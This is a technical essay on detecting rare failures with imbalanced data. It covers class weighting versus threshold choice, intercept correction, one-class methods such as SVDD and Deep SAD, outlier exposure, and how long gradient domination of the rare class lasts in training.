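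The slope of this loss with respect to the logit is (1 − p)q − w p(1 − q). Setting it to zero gives

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

The ideal odds are w times the true odds, so the ideal logit is the true logit plus ln w. For a weight of 99, ln w is about 4.6:

| True probability | True logit | Logit after weighting | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −2.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
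| 0.05 | −2.94 | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4.60 | 0.99 |

A case with a 5% chance of failure now gets a predicted probability of 84%. Every logit shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of cases and the recall at any fixed false positive rate stay the same. The weighted classifier catches more failures at the default threshold of 0.5 because that threshold corresponds to 0.01 on the old scale.

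Weighting the rare class by w and using a threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to using a threshold of 1/(1 + w) on the unweighted model's probabilities. This threshold minimises expected cost if w is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Many developers instead set w to the imbalance ratio. At 99:1, this treats a miss as 99 times as costly as a false alarm, whatever the real costs are.

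Resampling shifts the logits in the same way. Repeating each failure w times gives the same total loss as a weight of w. Fithian and Hastie (2014) use Bayes' rule in *Local Case-Control Sampling* to show that dropping normal cases at random also multiplies the odds of failure by a constant. Elkan calculated what fraction of normal cases to keep so that a threshold of 0.5 gives the desired decisions. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the fraction is one in 1,000, which would leave about 100 of 99,900 normal training cases. Moving the threshold achieves the same result without discarding any data.

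Elkan therefore advised developers to train on the data as given and then choose the threshold by weighing the consequences of each kind of error. He argued that rebalancing has little effect on two common kinds of classifier. Bayesian classifiers model each class separately, so changing the class sizes changes only their estimate of the base rate. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of tests on their features, end up with much the same tests at any class balance.

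Elkan did find that imbalance harms one step, pruning. After growing a tree, the program C4.5 removes branches that don't seem to reduce errors. When failures are rare, it often removes all of them and leaves a tree that calls every case normal. That tree gives every case the same score, so changing the threshold can't separate failures from normal cases. Elkan's solution was to skip pruning and smooth the probabilities instead.

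### Correcting the intercept

Because rebalancing adds a known constant to every logit, developers can subtract it afterwards. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended this to political scientists who study wars. Their example covered 303,814 pairs of countries, each observed in one year, of which only 1,042 were at war. Collecting detailed information on every pair is expensive, and most pairs say little about the causes of war. King and Zeng proposed keeping all the wars and only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting the intercept (the offset of the model):

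corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

Here τ is the prevalence in the population and ȳ is the prevalence in the training sample. If a researcher keeps equal numbers of wars and peaceful pairs, ȳ is 0.5 and the correction is ln(302,772 / 1,042), or about 5.67. The other weights need no correction if the model has the right form. King and Zeng showed that the same subtraction works for a neural network with a logit output, where it applies to the offset of the last layer. (Some training losses build the shift in from the start.)

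The correction is also useful when failures are rarer in use than they were in training. Suppose developers train a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts and use it where 8% are harmful. They should subtract ln(0.92 / 0.08), or about 2.4, from each logit. A reported probability of 0.90 then becomes 0.44. Elkan's version of this result assumes that only the proportions change and that failures and normal cases each look the same as before. If new kinds of failure appear, the correction won't help the monitor recognise them.

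### Too few failures to estimate the probabilities

The argument so far assumes that training recovers the true probabilities, which takes enough examples of failure. King and Zeng showed that with few failures, logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of failure even on data in natural proportions. They explained this using a model with a single feature that tends to be higher in failures. Thousands of normal cases show accurately how high the feature can get among normal cases, but five failures give a poor idea of how low it can get among failures, because the lowest value in a small sample is usually higher than the lowest in the population. The fitted boundary therefore lies too far towards the failures.

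For a simplified model in which only the intercept is unknown, they approximated the average error in the intercept as

(π̄ − 0.5) / (n π̄ (1 − π̄))

where n is the number of cases and π̄ is the average probability of failure. For rare failures this is close to −1 / (2 × number of failures). With 20 failures the intercept is about 0.025 too low, which makes the reported odds about 2.5% too small. With five failures the odds are about 10% too small.

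This bias is small compared with the random error. In the same simplified model, the standard deviation of the intercept is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures, which is 0.22 for 20 failures, or nine times the bias. Errors in the intercept alone do not affect the ranking, but random errors in the other weights do, and those also grow as failures become scarcer.

King and Zeng corrected for the bias and averaged each prediction over the remaining uncertainty in the weights, which raises low probabilities. In simulations with 20,000 cases, of which about 30 were events, their estimates differed from those of ordinary logistic regression by an average of 1.8 percentage points where the gap was widest. Their method had a smaller average squared error. In Leitgöb's simulations, described in *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, their correction went somewhat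 too far in samples of fewer than 200 cases. Leitgöb favoured adding a penalty to the training loss instead.

A low prevalence doesn't cause these errors if there are enough failures. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, compared three datasets with a prevalence of 2%. He considered 20 events in 1,000 cases a problem, 200 in 10,000 probably acceptable, and 2,000 in 100,000 perfectly good. Adding normal cases to a fixed set of failures lowers the prevalence but doesn't make the failures less informative. This supports the threshold view against gradient domination, but only when there are enough failures. A detector trained on only five failures may rank cases poorly, and moving the threshold can't improve the ranking.

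### When a straight model meets a curved boundary

The argument also assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, training finds the best approximation, and class weighting changes which approximation is best, so the ranking can change too.

Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with a fictitious disease. Half the population eats oatmeal, and 10% have a family history of the disease, independently of diet. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. The true logit therefore depends on the product of the two features, and lines of equal risk are curved. A linear model adds a fixed amount for each feature, so its lines of equal risk are straight.

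They fitted the linear model twice, once to the natural population and once to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. In the natural population, oatmeal appeared to raise the logit by 1.4. In the balanced sample, it appeared to lower it by 0.83. Solving for the remaining weights gives the logits below, with the intercept of the balanced fit corrected:

| Group | Share of population | True logit | Natural fit | Balanced fit |
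|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oatmeal, family history | 5% | −1 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| No oatmeal, family history | 5% | −4 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| No oatmeal, no history | 45% | −5 | −6.6 | −5.4 |
| Oatmeal, no history | 45% | −10 | −5.2 | −6.2 |

The natural fit puts the two groups with a family history in the right order and the other two in the wrong order. The balanced fit does the reverse. At a false positive rate of 3.7%, the natural fit flags exactly the group at highest risk and catches 77% of the sick, while the balanced fit starts with the wrong group and catches 4%. But at a false positive rate of 54%, the balanced fit catches 99.9% and the natural fit 83%. Correcting the intercept can't fix either ranking.

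The difference arises because an error in the logit matters most where it changes the probability most. Without weighting, this happens near a true probability of 0.5, so the riskiest cases dominate the fit when failures are rare. Weighting gives lower-risk cases more influence. With a weight of 99, the point of greatest influence moves to about 0.09.

Developers who use simple models have a legitimate reason to weight classes. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, showed that cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the costs of errors at every threshold. They proposed putting more weight on thresholds near the one that will be used. They expected this to help linear models much more than flexible ones, because flexible models can fit the probabilities well everywhere.

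In the oatmeal example, adding the product of the two features removes the problem. The model can then represent all four groups exactly, and with enough data the two fits agree. But real detectors have many features, and Fithian and Hastie note that a model with 1,000 features would need 500,500 extra terms to include all the squares and products, and would still lack the cubic ones. More terms make the model more flexible, but more weights must then be estimated from the same few failures. A detector can therefore miss failures because its model is too simple or because it has too few examples to fit a richer one.

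### What rebalancing should leave unchanged

If the threshold is the whole problem, class weighting and resampling should raise both recall and false alarms at the default threshold but leave recall at any fixed false positive rate unchanged. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal and unknown*, reported an early result of this kind, in which resampling, moving the threshold and changing the costs all gave classifiers on the same ROC curve. Since lowering the threshold also raises recall, a method counts as evidence against this view if it raises recall at a fixed false positive rate, not just at the default threshold. The model must also be flexible enough to rule out a poor fit as the cause of the improvement, and the failures numerous enough to rule out chance.

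In 2000, Provost thought that a shortage of rare examples was certainly part of the problem under extreme imbalance, so he did not blame the threshold alone. He also considered it an open question whether rebalancing could systematically improve predictions.

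## The case for modelling normal behaviour alone

A third explanation starts from the shortage of failures that Provost noticed. On this view, failures are too few and too varied to define a class, so a detector trained to tell two classes apart learns the handful of failures in its training data and misses the rest. The remedy is a one-class method, which learns from normal cases alone.

Two-class training assumes that cases of the same class resemble each other. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) argues that this holds for normal cases but not for anomalies, which may have nothing in common except that they are not normal. Twenty recorded truck breakdowns show at most twenty ways of breaking down, and the next truck may break down in another way. Normal driving varies much less, and a truck maker has tens of thousands of records of it.

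### The smallest sphere around the normal cases

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin presented in *Support Vector Data Description* (2004), looks for the smallest sphere that holds most of the normal training cases. The detector then flags any new case that falls outside. With centre c, radius R and n training cases, training solves

minimise R² + (1 / νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

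Here φ(xᵢ) stands for the features computed from case xᵢ, and ξᵢ is a slack term. The slack is the amount by which the case's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², or zero if the case is inside the sphere. The slack terms allow the sphere to exclude, at a penalty, an odd training case that could otherwise stretch it a long way.

The parameter ν (nu) sets how heavily slack is penalised, and so the share of training cases left outside the sphere. Suppose there are 10,000 training cases and ν is 0.01, so each unit of slack adds 1/100 to the penalty. If 150 cases lie outside, raising R² by a small amount reduces the penalty by 1.5 times that amount, so the sphere grows. If only 50 lie outside, lowering R² by a small amount raises the penalty by half that amount, so the sphere shrinks. The two effects balance at 100 cases, or 1%. Strictly, ν is an upper limit on the share of training cases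 outside the sphere and a lower limit on the share outside it or exactly on its surface.

Developers can therefore choose the false positive rate in advance, without any examples of failure. The rate on new normal cases should be close to ν as long as the training set is large and representative, but the objective does not constrain recall.

The one-class support vector machine, from Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, uses a flat boundary with weights w and an offset ρ:

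minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1 / νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Training places this boundary as far as possible from the origin, the point where all features are zero, while keeping most normal cases on the far side. The origin stands in for the missing second class. This choice makes sense with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. The popular Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as cases get further apart. Then w · φ(x) is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and some of the training cases. The detector flags x when this sum is below ρ, which means that x resembles too few of the known normal cases.

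With a Gaussian kernel, the sphere and the flat boundary give the same detector. Its boundary can curve in the space of the original measurements, or enclose several separate regions if there are several kinds of normal case.

### Unusual and severe are different properties

For example, a one-class detector might use a single measurement that is normally distributed among normal cases, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The shortest interval that holds 99% of normal cases runs from −2.58 to 2.58, so a detector set to flag 1% of them uses those two values as its boundary and flags everything outside.

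If failures have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, this detector catches 92% of them without being trained on any failures. If they have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it catches none, because nearly all of them lie between 0.4 and 1.6, where normal cases are common.

The table compares this detector with two-class detectors at the same 1% false positive rate. It assumes that each two-class detector has learned its training failures perfectly:

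| Failures in use | One-class | Two-class, trained on failures around 4 | Two-class, trained on failures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 4, spread 1 | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Around −4, spread 1 | 92% | 0% | 95% |
| Around 1, spread 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Knowing the failures in the first row adds only three points of recall. The gain comes from testing only one side of the distribution, which allows the threshold there to drop from 2.58 to 2.33. The second row is the strongest argument for one-class methods, because a detector that has learned to flag high values never flags a low one, however extreme.

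The third row is the main argument against one-class detectors. They measure how unusual a case is, so they work only to the extent that severe cases are also unusual. A sound truck may send strange readings in extreme cold, and a cracked part may leave every reading normal until it breaks. Labels help a little with failures that look normal, raising recall from 0% to 8%, but solving the problem requires another measurement in which those failures stand out.

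Rare harmless cases can cause false alarms even when they appear in the training data. Suppose 0.5% of a fleet are snowploughs whose readings are far from those of the other trucks. With ν at 1%, the smallest sphere can leave every snowplough outside, making up half of the false alarms. A two-class detector could learn from the same records that snowploughs are normal. Lowering ν also reduces recall, because the detector stops flagging the least unusual cases first, whether or not they are harmless. In the example, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% widens the interval to ±3.89 and reduces recall on the failures around 4 from 92% to 54%.

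Modelling normal behaviour alone also implicitly assumes that failures are equally likely everywhere in feature space. The best possible detector ranks each case by its density among failures divided by its density among normal cases, while a one-class detector uses only the second density. The two rankings agree if the assumption holds, but the more real failures cluster in particular places, the more a one-class detector loses by ignoring where they occur.

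### One telltale measurement among a hundred

Real detectors use many measurements, most of them unrelated to any given failure. Suppose there are 100 independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution among normal cases, and a failure shifts one of them by 4. The squared distance from the centre averages 100 for normal cases, with a standard deviation of about 14. The failure adds only 16 to that average.

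At a 1% false positive rate, a sphere around the normal cases catches 92% of these failures with one measurement, 58% with ten and 11% with a hundred. A two-class detector that uses only the relevant measurement still catches 95%. The irrelevant measurements cause the drop, and normal data alone can't show which ones they are.

For this reason the older one-class methods usually depended on engineers to choose good features by hand. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) point to a second limit in *Deep One-Class Classification*, the amount of computation required. Kernel methods compare training cases in pairs, so without approximations the computation grows at least with the square of the number of cases. 100,000 normal cases form about 5 billion pairs.

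### Deep SVDD and the absence of a contest

Their alternative, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to produce the features. The network φ, with weights W, maps each normal case to a point, and training moves these points towards a fixed centre c:

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

The second sum runs over the network's layers and keeps the weights small. After training, the anomaly score of a new case is its squared distance from c. To bring thousands of different normal cases close to one point, the network has to extract what they have in common. A failure that lacks these common features should land farther from c. Ruff and colleagues also describe a version with a radius, slack and ν, in which training alternates between updating the weights and the radius.

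Gradient domination can't occur when a method models only normal behaviour. Every term in the loss comes from a case that the method treats as normal, so there is no rare-class gradient to override. The imbalance ratio has no effect either, and more normal cases improve the model of normal behaviour.

The common class's larger gradient is even an advantage if some unlabelled failures slip into the training data. The loss pulls those failures towards the centre too, but when there are very few, they have little influence on what the network learns. Larger numbers do harm, and every method tested in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* got worse as the training set contained more unlabelled anomalies.

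### With one class, nothing opposes a constant

When the network trains only on normal cases, the loss is lowest if they all land exactly on the centre c, and the easiest way to achieve this is to send every input there. Failures and normal cases then all have a distance of zero, so the detector can't rank them. Ruff and colleagues call this "hypersphere collapse" because the radius of the sphere shrinks to zero.

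Ruff and colleagues proved that collapse is an optimal solution under either of two conditions that look harmless. One is that training can also adjust the centre, c. When all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output for every input, and the loss is zero if c moves to that output. Ruff and colleagues therefore fix c before minimising this loss. They first train the network to compress the inputs so that a second network can rebuild them, and then set c to the first network's average output on some of the data.

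The other condition is a bias term, or offset, in any hidden layer. If that layer's weights are zero, its output depends only on the bias term, and the later layers can turn this constant into any value of c. A Deep SVDD network therefore cannot use bias terms, which most networks have. The method also restricts the choice of units, because a unit with a bounded output can get stuck at its limit and act as a constant.

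The constant solution also appears in two-class training, where networks first learn the base rate and ignore the input. This phase is temporary because errors on failures keep training the network to tell the classes apart. Deep SVDD trains only on normal examples, so it has no such errors to move it away from the constant solution.

*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two additions to the loss so that these restrictions can be dropped. One injects noise through a cross-entropy term, and the other adds a penalty when the outputs in a batch vary less than a threshold. But *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes how to prevent collapse as a recurring question, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first deficiency of the original method.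 The 2026 paper also objects that Deep SVDD estimates its centre and radius by rules of thumb, which may not give the best sphere.

Avoiding total collapse doesn't guarantee useful features. A common test uses small photographs, with one kind of object treated as normal and nine other kinds as anomalies. Deep SVDD has an average AUROC of 64.8% on this test, compared with 50% for guessing. The network learned what the normal photographs have in common, but photographs of other things share many of the same features.

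### When known failures are worth learning from

Most developers have at least a few failures on record, so they have to decide whether to use them. In the example with 100 measurements, a single labelled failure would usually show which measurement to watch. The shifted measurement is about 4, while the most extreme of the other 99 is typically about 2.7 from zero.

A two-class detector that monitors this measurement catches 95% of failures of the known kind. It catches only 1% of failures that shift any other measurement, which is the same as its false positive rate. The one-class detector catches 11% of failures of every kind. The two-class detector therefore catches more failures overall if more than about one in nine future failures is of the known kind.

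By contrast, with a single measurement, the one-class detector catches 92% of failures on both sides. A two-class detector trained on failures around 4 does better only if at least 97% of future failures fall on that side.

The number of labelled failures can't settle the choice by itself, then. It also depends on how closely future failures resemble past ones, and on how badly irrelevant features weaken the one-class score. (A detector can also combine both kinds of evidence. Tax and Duin already allowed known failures to tighten the sphere.)

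### Two-class classifiers with fewer and fewer failures

In *One-Class versus Binary Classification* (2012), Bellinger, Sharma and Japkowicz looked for the point at which two-class classifiers stop being the better choice. Using two artificial datasets and seven real ones, most of them medical, they kept the common class fixed and shrank the rare class in 20 steps. At each step they trained four two-class classifiers: a neural network, a decision tree, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method.

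They also trained two one-class methods. The autoassociator is a network that compresses each input and then reconstructs it, so a badly reconstructed input is probably unusual. The other method estimates the density of the normal cases using an artificial second class. They measured performance by the geometric mean of recall and one minus the false positive rate. This mean is zero for a detector that flags nothing.

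The two-class classifiers got worse as the rare class shrank, and at the extreme they generally fell below the one-class methods, which stayed roughly level. Dividing the number of normal cases by the ratio at which the decline began gives the number of rare cases left at that point:

| Dataset | Normal cases | Imbalance ratio when decline began | Rare cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 123 | 6.5 | 19 |
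| Sonar | 111 | 2.9 | 38 |
| Heart disease | 150 | 2.5 | 60 |
| Breast cancer | 357 | 4.8 | 74 |
| Ionosphere | 225 | 3.0 | 75 |
| Thyroid disease | 3,541 | 37 | 96 |
| Diabetes | 500 | 3.7 | 134 |

The ratios range from 2.5 to 37, so there is no single ratio at which two-class training starts to fail. The counts of rare cases vary less, from 19 to 134. The decline began at a far higher ratio on the thyroid data than on the heart data, but the thyroid data also had more rare cases left at that point. This fits Allison's point that the number of rare cases matters more than their share.

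These results support one-class methods less strongly than they seem to. The two-class classifiers ran with default settings, and Bellinger and colleagues do not report adjusting the classifiers' thresholds, but the autoassociator's threshold was set using labelled rare cases in the training set. A two-class classifier that still ranked cases well could have scored below the autoassociator only because its threshold was too high.

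Their theoretical argument has the same weakness. They point out that when one class is much more common, a classifier that minimises errors will almost always choose it, whereas a one-class method ignores the base rate. But moving the classifier's threshold also solves this problem. They also claim that rarity makes the density of the rare class lower almost everywhere, which doesn't follow, because each class's density adds up to 1 over all possible cases, however few examples there are.

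The last steps of the experiment also had very few rare cases left, about 5% of the original number, or between 2 and 15 in the real datasets. Recall measured on so few cases varies a lot by chance, and Bellinger and colleagues attribute the small changes in the one-class scores to changes in the test set.

They found that some two-class classifiers cope with considerable imbalance, and they recommend one-class methods only when the rare class provides far too little information. Bellinger, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling a Longer Life*, similarly described resampling and two-class training as suited to manageable imbalance, and one-class methods as suited to imbalance beyond a certain level. Japkowicz herself had found in 2000 that a two-class network trained with resampling beat a one-class network on an artificial task with one input.

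### Deep SAD uses both kinds of evidence

Deep SAD, the method introduced in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extends Deep SVDD to use a few labelled cases. It keeps the same loss for n unlabelled cases, most of which it assumes to be normal, and adds a term for m labelled ones:

minimise (1/(n+m)) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (η/(n+m)) Σ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²)^ỹⱼ + weight decay

The label ỹⱼ is +1 for a known normal case and −1 for a known anomaly, and it is the exponent on the squared distance from the centre. At distance d, a known normal case therefore adds d² to the loss, while a known anomaly adds 1/d². Training moves normal cases towards the centre and anomalies away from it. The anomalies don't have to cluster together, so they need not resemble each other.

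Training diverged with the simpler loss of −d² for anomalies, because it could lower that loss without limit by pushing anomalies ever further away. With 1/d², the push weakens as d grows.

With labelled failures in the training set, their gradients again compete with those of normal cases, but this loss pushes a failure hardest when it is close to the centre and so looks most normal. The slope of d² is 2d and the slope of 1/d² is −2/d³. If η is 1, a known failure at distance 0.1 pushes outward 10,000 times as hard as a normal case at the same distance pulls inward, but at distance 2 it pushes only one sixteenth as hard. If all cases started at the same distance and normal cases outnumbered failures 999 to 1, the failures' total push would be larger at any distance below about 0.18. Whether a network starts in that range depends on the scale of its outputs.

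The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). In each dataset, one of the ten classes was normal and the other nine were anomalies. In the first experiment, all the labelled anomalies came from one class but the test set included all nine, so eight kinds of anomaly were new to the detector. The results for each share of labelled data are averages over 90 combinations of normal class and known anomaly class.

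With few labels, an ordinary two-class network did poorly on the new kinds of anomaly. Deep SAD benefited from the labels and still detected new kinds, with its clearest lead on CIFAR-10. Its performance changed fairly little as η varied from 0.01 to 100.

Another experiment tested the variety of failures separately from their number by drawing the labelled anomalies from more and more classes while keeping the labelled share at 5%. Detection improved as variety increased. The two-class network was the most sensitive to variety. It caught up on the digits and clothing but not on CIFAR-10, where 5% seems to have been too little for it.

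This is good evidence that failures are too varied, because neither the imbalance ratio nor the number of labelled examples changed. It supports combining both kinds of evidence rather than ignoring known failures. Deep methods also had an advantage only on complex data. On small datasets with few features, older kernel methods seemed slightly better, though their settings had been tuned on part of the test data.

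### Random photographs as stand-ins for failures

If real failures are scarce, developers can also train on abnormal examples that aren't failures. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich named this *outlier exposure* and used it with images, for which the internet provides an almost unlimited supply of outliers. If a detector's normal class is photographs of cats, the outliers could be random photographs of anything else.

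Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) found in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* that a two-class network does not handle such data badly, even though a random sample can't represent everything that isn't a cat. They compared a standard classifier with a hypersphere classifier, which gives each case a probability of being normal of exp(−‖φ(x)‖²). Both use cross-entropy, but the standard classifier draws a flat boundary through the network's features, while the hypersphere classifier draws a sphere around the normal cases. The training outliers never included the classes used as anomalies in the test.

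The average AUROC was as follows, with ten normal classes for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. GT+ is a method that learns from transformed copies of the normal images:

| Method | Trained on | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | normal images only | 64.8% | – |
| GT+ | normal images only | 90.1% | – |
| GT+ | normal images and outliers | 95.6% | 85.7% |
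| Deep SAD | normal images and outliers | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| Hypersphere classifier | normal images and outliers | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Standard classifier | normal images and outliers | 96.1% | 97.7% |

The standard classifier performed slightly better in both tests and needed very few outliers. On ImageNet, 64 random images were enough for it to beat the earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, it was competitive with the best methods trained on normal images alone when it had 128 outliers and 5,000 normal images, or about 39 normal images per outlier.

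Ruff and colleagues suggest that a photograph contains information at many scales, from fine textures to whole objects, so each outlier provides many examples of what is not normal. They tested this by blurring 64 outliers to remove fine detail. Even slight blurring lowered performance, and with stronger blurring the hypersphere classifier overtook the standard one. On MNIST's simple digit images, the hypersphere classifier was better at every level of blurring. The argument for a compact description of normality therefore seems to hold for simple inputs and for outliers that carry little information.

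An incidental result from Ruff and colleagues bears on gradient domination. They trained a classifier on ImageNet with focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy designed for imbalanced classes, and reached an AUROC of 97.5%, whereas earlier researchers had reached just 56.1% with a similar classifier and the same loss. A badly chosen threshold can't explain the gap, because AUROC doesn't depend on one. The earlier code wasn't public, so Ruff and colleagues couldn't find the cause, but they suspect that the earlier batches didn't contain balanced numbers of normal images and outliers. If they are right, training may have neglected the normal class, since the available outliers far outnumbered the normal images of any one class. But nobody has confirmed that the batches were the cause, and the two implementations may have differed in other ways.

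A follow-up, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), reports that with 256 random outliers, a standard classifier beat every other method trained from scratch on ImageNet. A single well-chosen outlier gave competitive results. With only a few outliers, methods that also model the normal class depended less on which outliers were used.

These tests are easier than most failure detection. The anomalies are whole images of a different kind of object, and images that are not cats are easy to collect. Truck faults have no similar supply of stand-ins. Random sensor readings would look nothing like a real fault, so a detector could learn to reject them without learning anything about faults. The figures are also all AUROCs, which can be high even when recall is low at the false positive rates that a working detector needs.

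Ruff and colleagues call for harder benchmarks and do not claim that standard classifiers trained with outliers solve anomaly detection in general. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* found limits when the normal data contain several distinct kinds of case and when the anomalies are subtle. Both conditions are common in failure detection. Ordinary traffic to a language model covers many subjects, and the cyberattack requests that Kramár and colleagues wanted to catch closely resembled legitimate ones.

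## Whether the domination outlasts early training

Gradient domination matters for a finished detector only if its effects last. A developer can fix the problem by training for longer if the common class only delays the learning of failures, but not if it changes the network that training ends with.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with a single weight x to show how the domination can persist however long training runs. The common class's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The rare class's loss is δ(x − c)²/2, which is lowest at x = c, where the small number δ represents how rare failures are. The total is lowest at x = δc / (1 + δ), or about 0.01c if δ is 0.01. At that point the rare class's loss is only 2% below its value at x = 0, and further training doesn't lower it. Unlike this single weight, a network with millions of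 weights can often suit both classes, and then long enough training may bring both losses close to zero.

### Where a training step favours the common class

Bachoc and colleagues asked for which weights an ordinary small step lowers the common class's loss. A small step can raise the loss only of the class with the shorter gradient, so it can raise the common class's loss while lowering the rare class's only once the common class's gradient is no longer the longer of the two. This happens close to a point where the common class's gradient is zero.

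How close depends on how rare failures are. Suppose the rare class's gradient is never longer than τ, and the common class's gradient grows by at least m for each unit of distance from a flat point. The common class's gradient can then be shorter than τ only within τ/m of a flat point. (The full proof gives 2τ/m.) With a tenth as many failures, τ and this distance are both about a tenth as large. Almost everywhere outside this distance, training on all the data improves the common class. The proof assumes that the loss curves in every direction around the flat points. This is a strong assumption for a large network, although weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes it more plausible.

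Each flat point of the common class's loss also has a counterpart, within 4τ/m, where the total loss is flat. A network could learn the first point without seeing any failures, while the second takes the failures into account. To measure the distance between the two, Bachoc and colleagues used photographs of cars and trucks in which a rare group made up about 3%. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the common group's loss alone and then on the total loss. Over 30 runs, the second phase changed the weights by an average of only 0.6% of their overall length, but it took 469 passes through the data because the gradients between the two points are tiny.

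### How long catching up takes

Bachoc and colleagues also proved minimum times for gradient descent with very small steps. If Λ is the largest curvature of the total loss, closing all but a fraction ε of the gap between the two points takes at least

(1/Λ) ln(1/ε)

units of time, where one unit is 1/η steps at a learning rate of η. The imbalance ratio doesn't appear in this bound. Rarity prolongs only the earlier stage, in which the network learns to handle the common class, and the bound on that stage grows with the logarithm of 1/τ. In the one-weight model, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a start at x = −2c, reaching x = 0 takes about 525 steps if δ is 0.01 and about 990 if it is 0.0001. Covering 99% of the remaining distance takes about 460 steps in both cases. Making failures 100 times rarer doesn't even double the time.

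These bounds apply to an unlucky path that passes exactly through a flat point of the common class's loss, and real training can take much longer than the minimum. So experiments are needed to measure how long the delay lasts.

Bachoc and colleagues kept all 5,000 training images in nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and reduced the tenth class to between 50 and 4,000. They counted the passes until overall training accuracy reached 90%, and then the extra passes until accuracy on the rare class did too. The table gives the extra passes as a percentage of the first count:

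| Network | Weights | 50 rare images | 500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

If a ResNet-18 took 20 passes to reach 90% overall, it would need about 58 more for a class with 50 images. The rare class caught up in every case, and the largest network had the shortest delays. Cutting the rare class from 1,500 images to 50, a thirtyfold reduction, made ResNet-18's relative delay only 2.6 times as long. But with 50 images, the network recognised almost none of them for about 60 passes. A developer who stopped training at that point might have concluded that the network couldn't learn the class.

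The delay occurs with census data as well as photographs. It was 416% on a training set in which high-income women made up 3% of the examples. All these figures are based on training accuracy, so they show that domination is a delay in fitting the training examples. They don't measure how well the network recognises new failures once it has caught up.

### Equal steps for rare and common features

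In these calculations, every step was proportional to the gradient, but many optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into steps) rescale the gradient first. A model with two weights, a and b, shows why this matters. Suppose 99.9% of cases are normal and 0.1% are failures, and the cases in each class share a feature that the other class lacks. Weight a sets the logit for normal cases, and weight b sets it for failures. Both weights start at zero, so the model predicts 0.5 for every case.

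The average gradient is then 0.4995 for a and −0.0005 for b, and the first steps are as follows:

| Method | Change in a | Change in b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 1 | −0.4995 | +0.0005 |
| Sign descent, step size 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Newton's method | −2 | +2 |

With gradient descent, weight a reaches −2 in 8 steps, while weight b takes about 8,400 steps to reach +2. Sign descent takes 200 steps for each, because it keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and so moves both weights equally far per step. Newton's method also cancels the effect of rarity, because it divides the gradient by the curvature, and rarity shrinks both by the same factor.

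However, sign descent gives every weight the same step size without balancing the classes' influence on each weight. If the model also had an offset that applied to every case, normal cases would contribute 0.4995 to its gradient and failures −0.0005. The total would be 0.499, so sign descent would take a full step in the direction that suits normal cases. Sign descent therefore helps only to the extent that failures depend on weights that normal cases hardly affect. Per-class normalisation also corrects the weights that both classes share.

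The popular optimizer Adam resembles sign descent. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If one batch in ten contains a failure, the average gradient on b is a tenth of its size in that batch and the square root is about a third, so b's steps are about a third as large as a's. With plain gradient descent, they were 999 times smaller than a's. AdamW is Adam with separate weight decay. A newer optimizer, Muon, approximates spectral descent, which treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the step equally strong in each independent direction that appears in the gradient.

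### How the delay grows as failures get rarer

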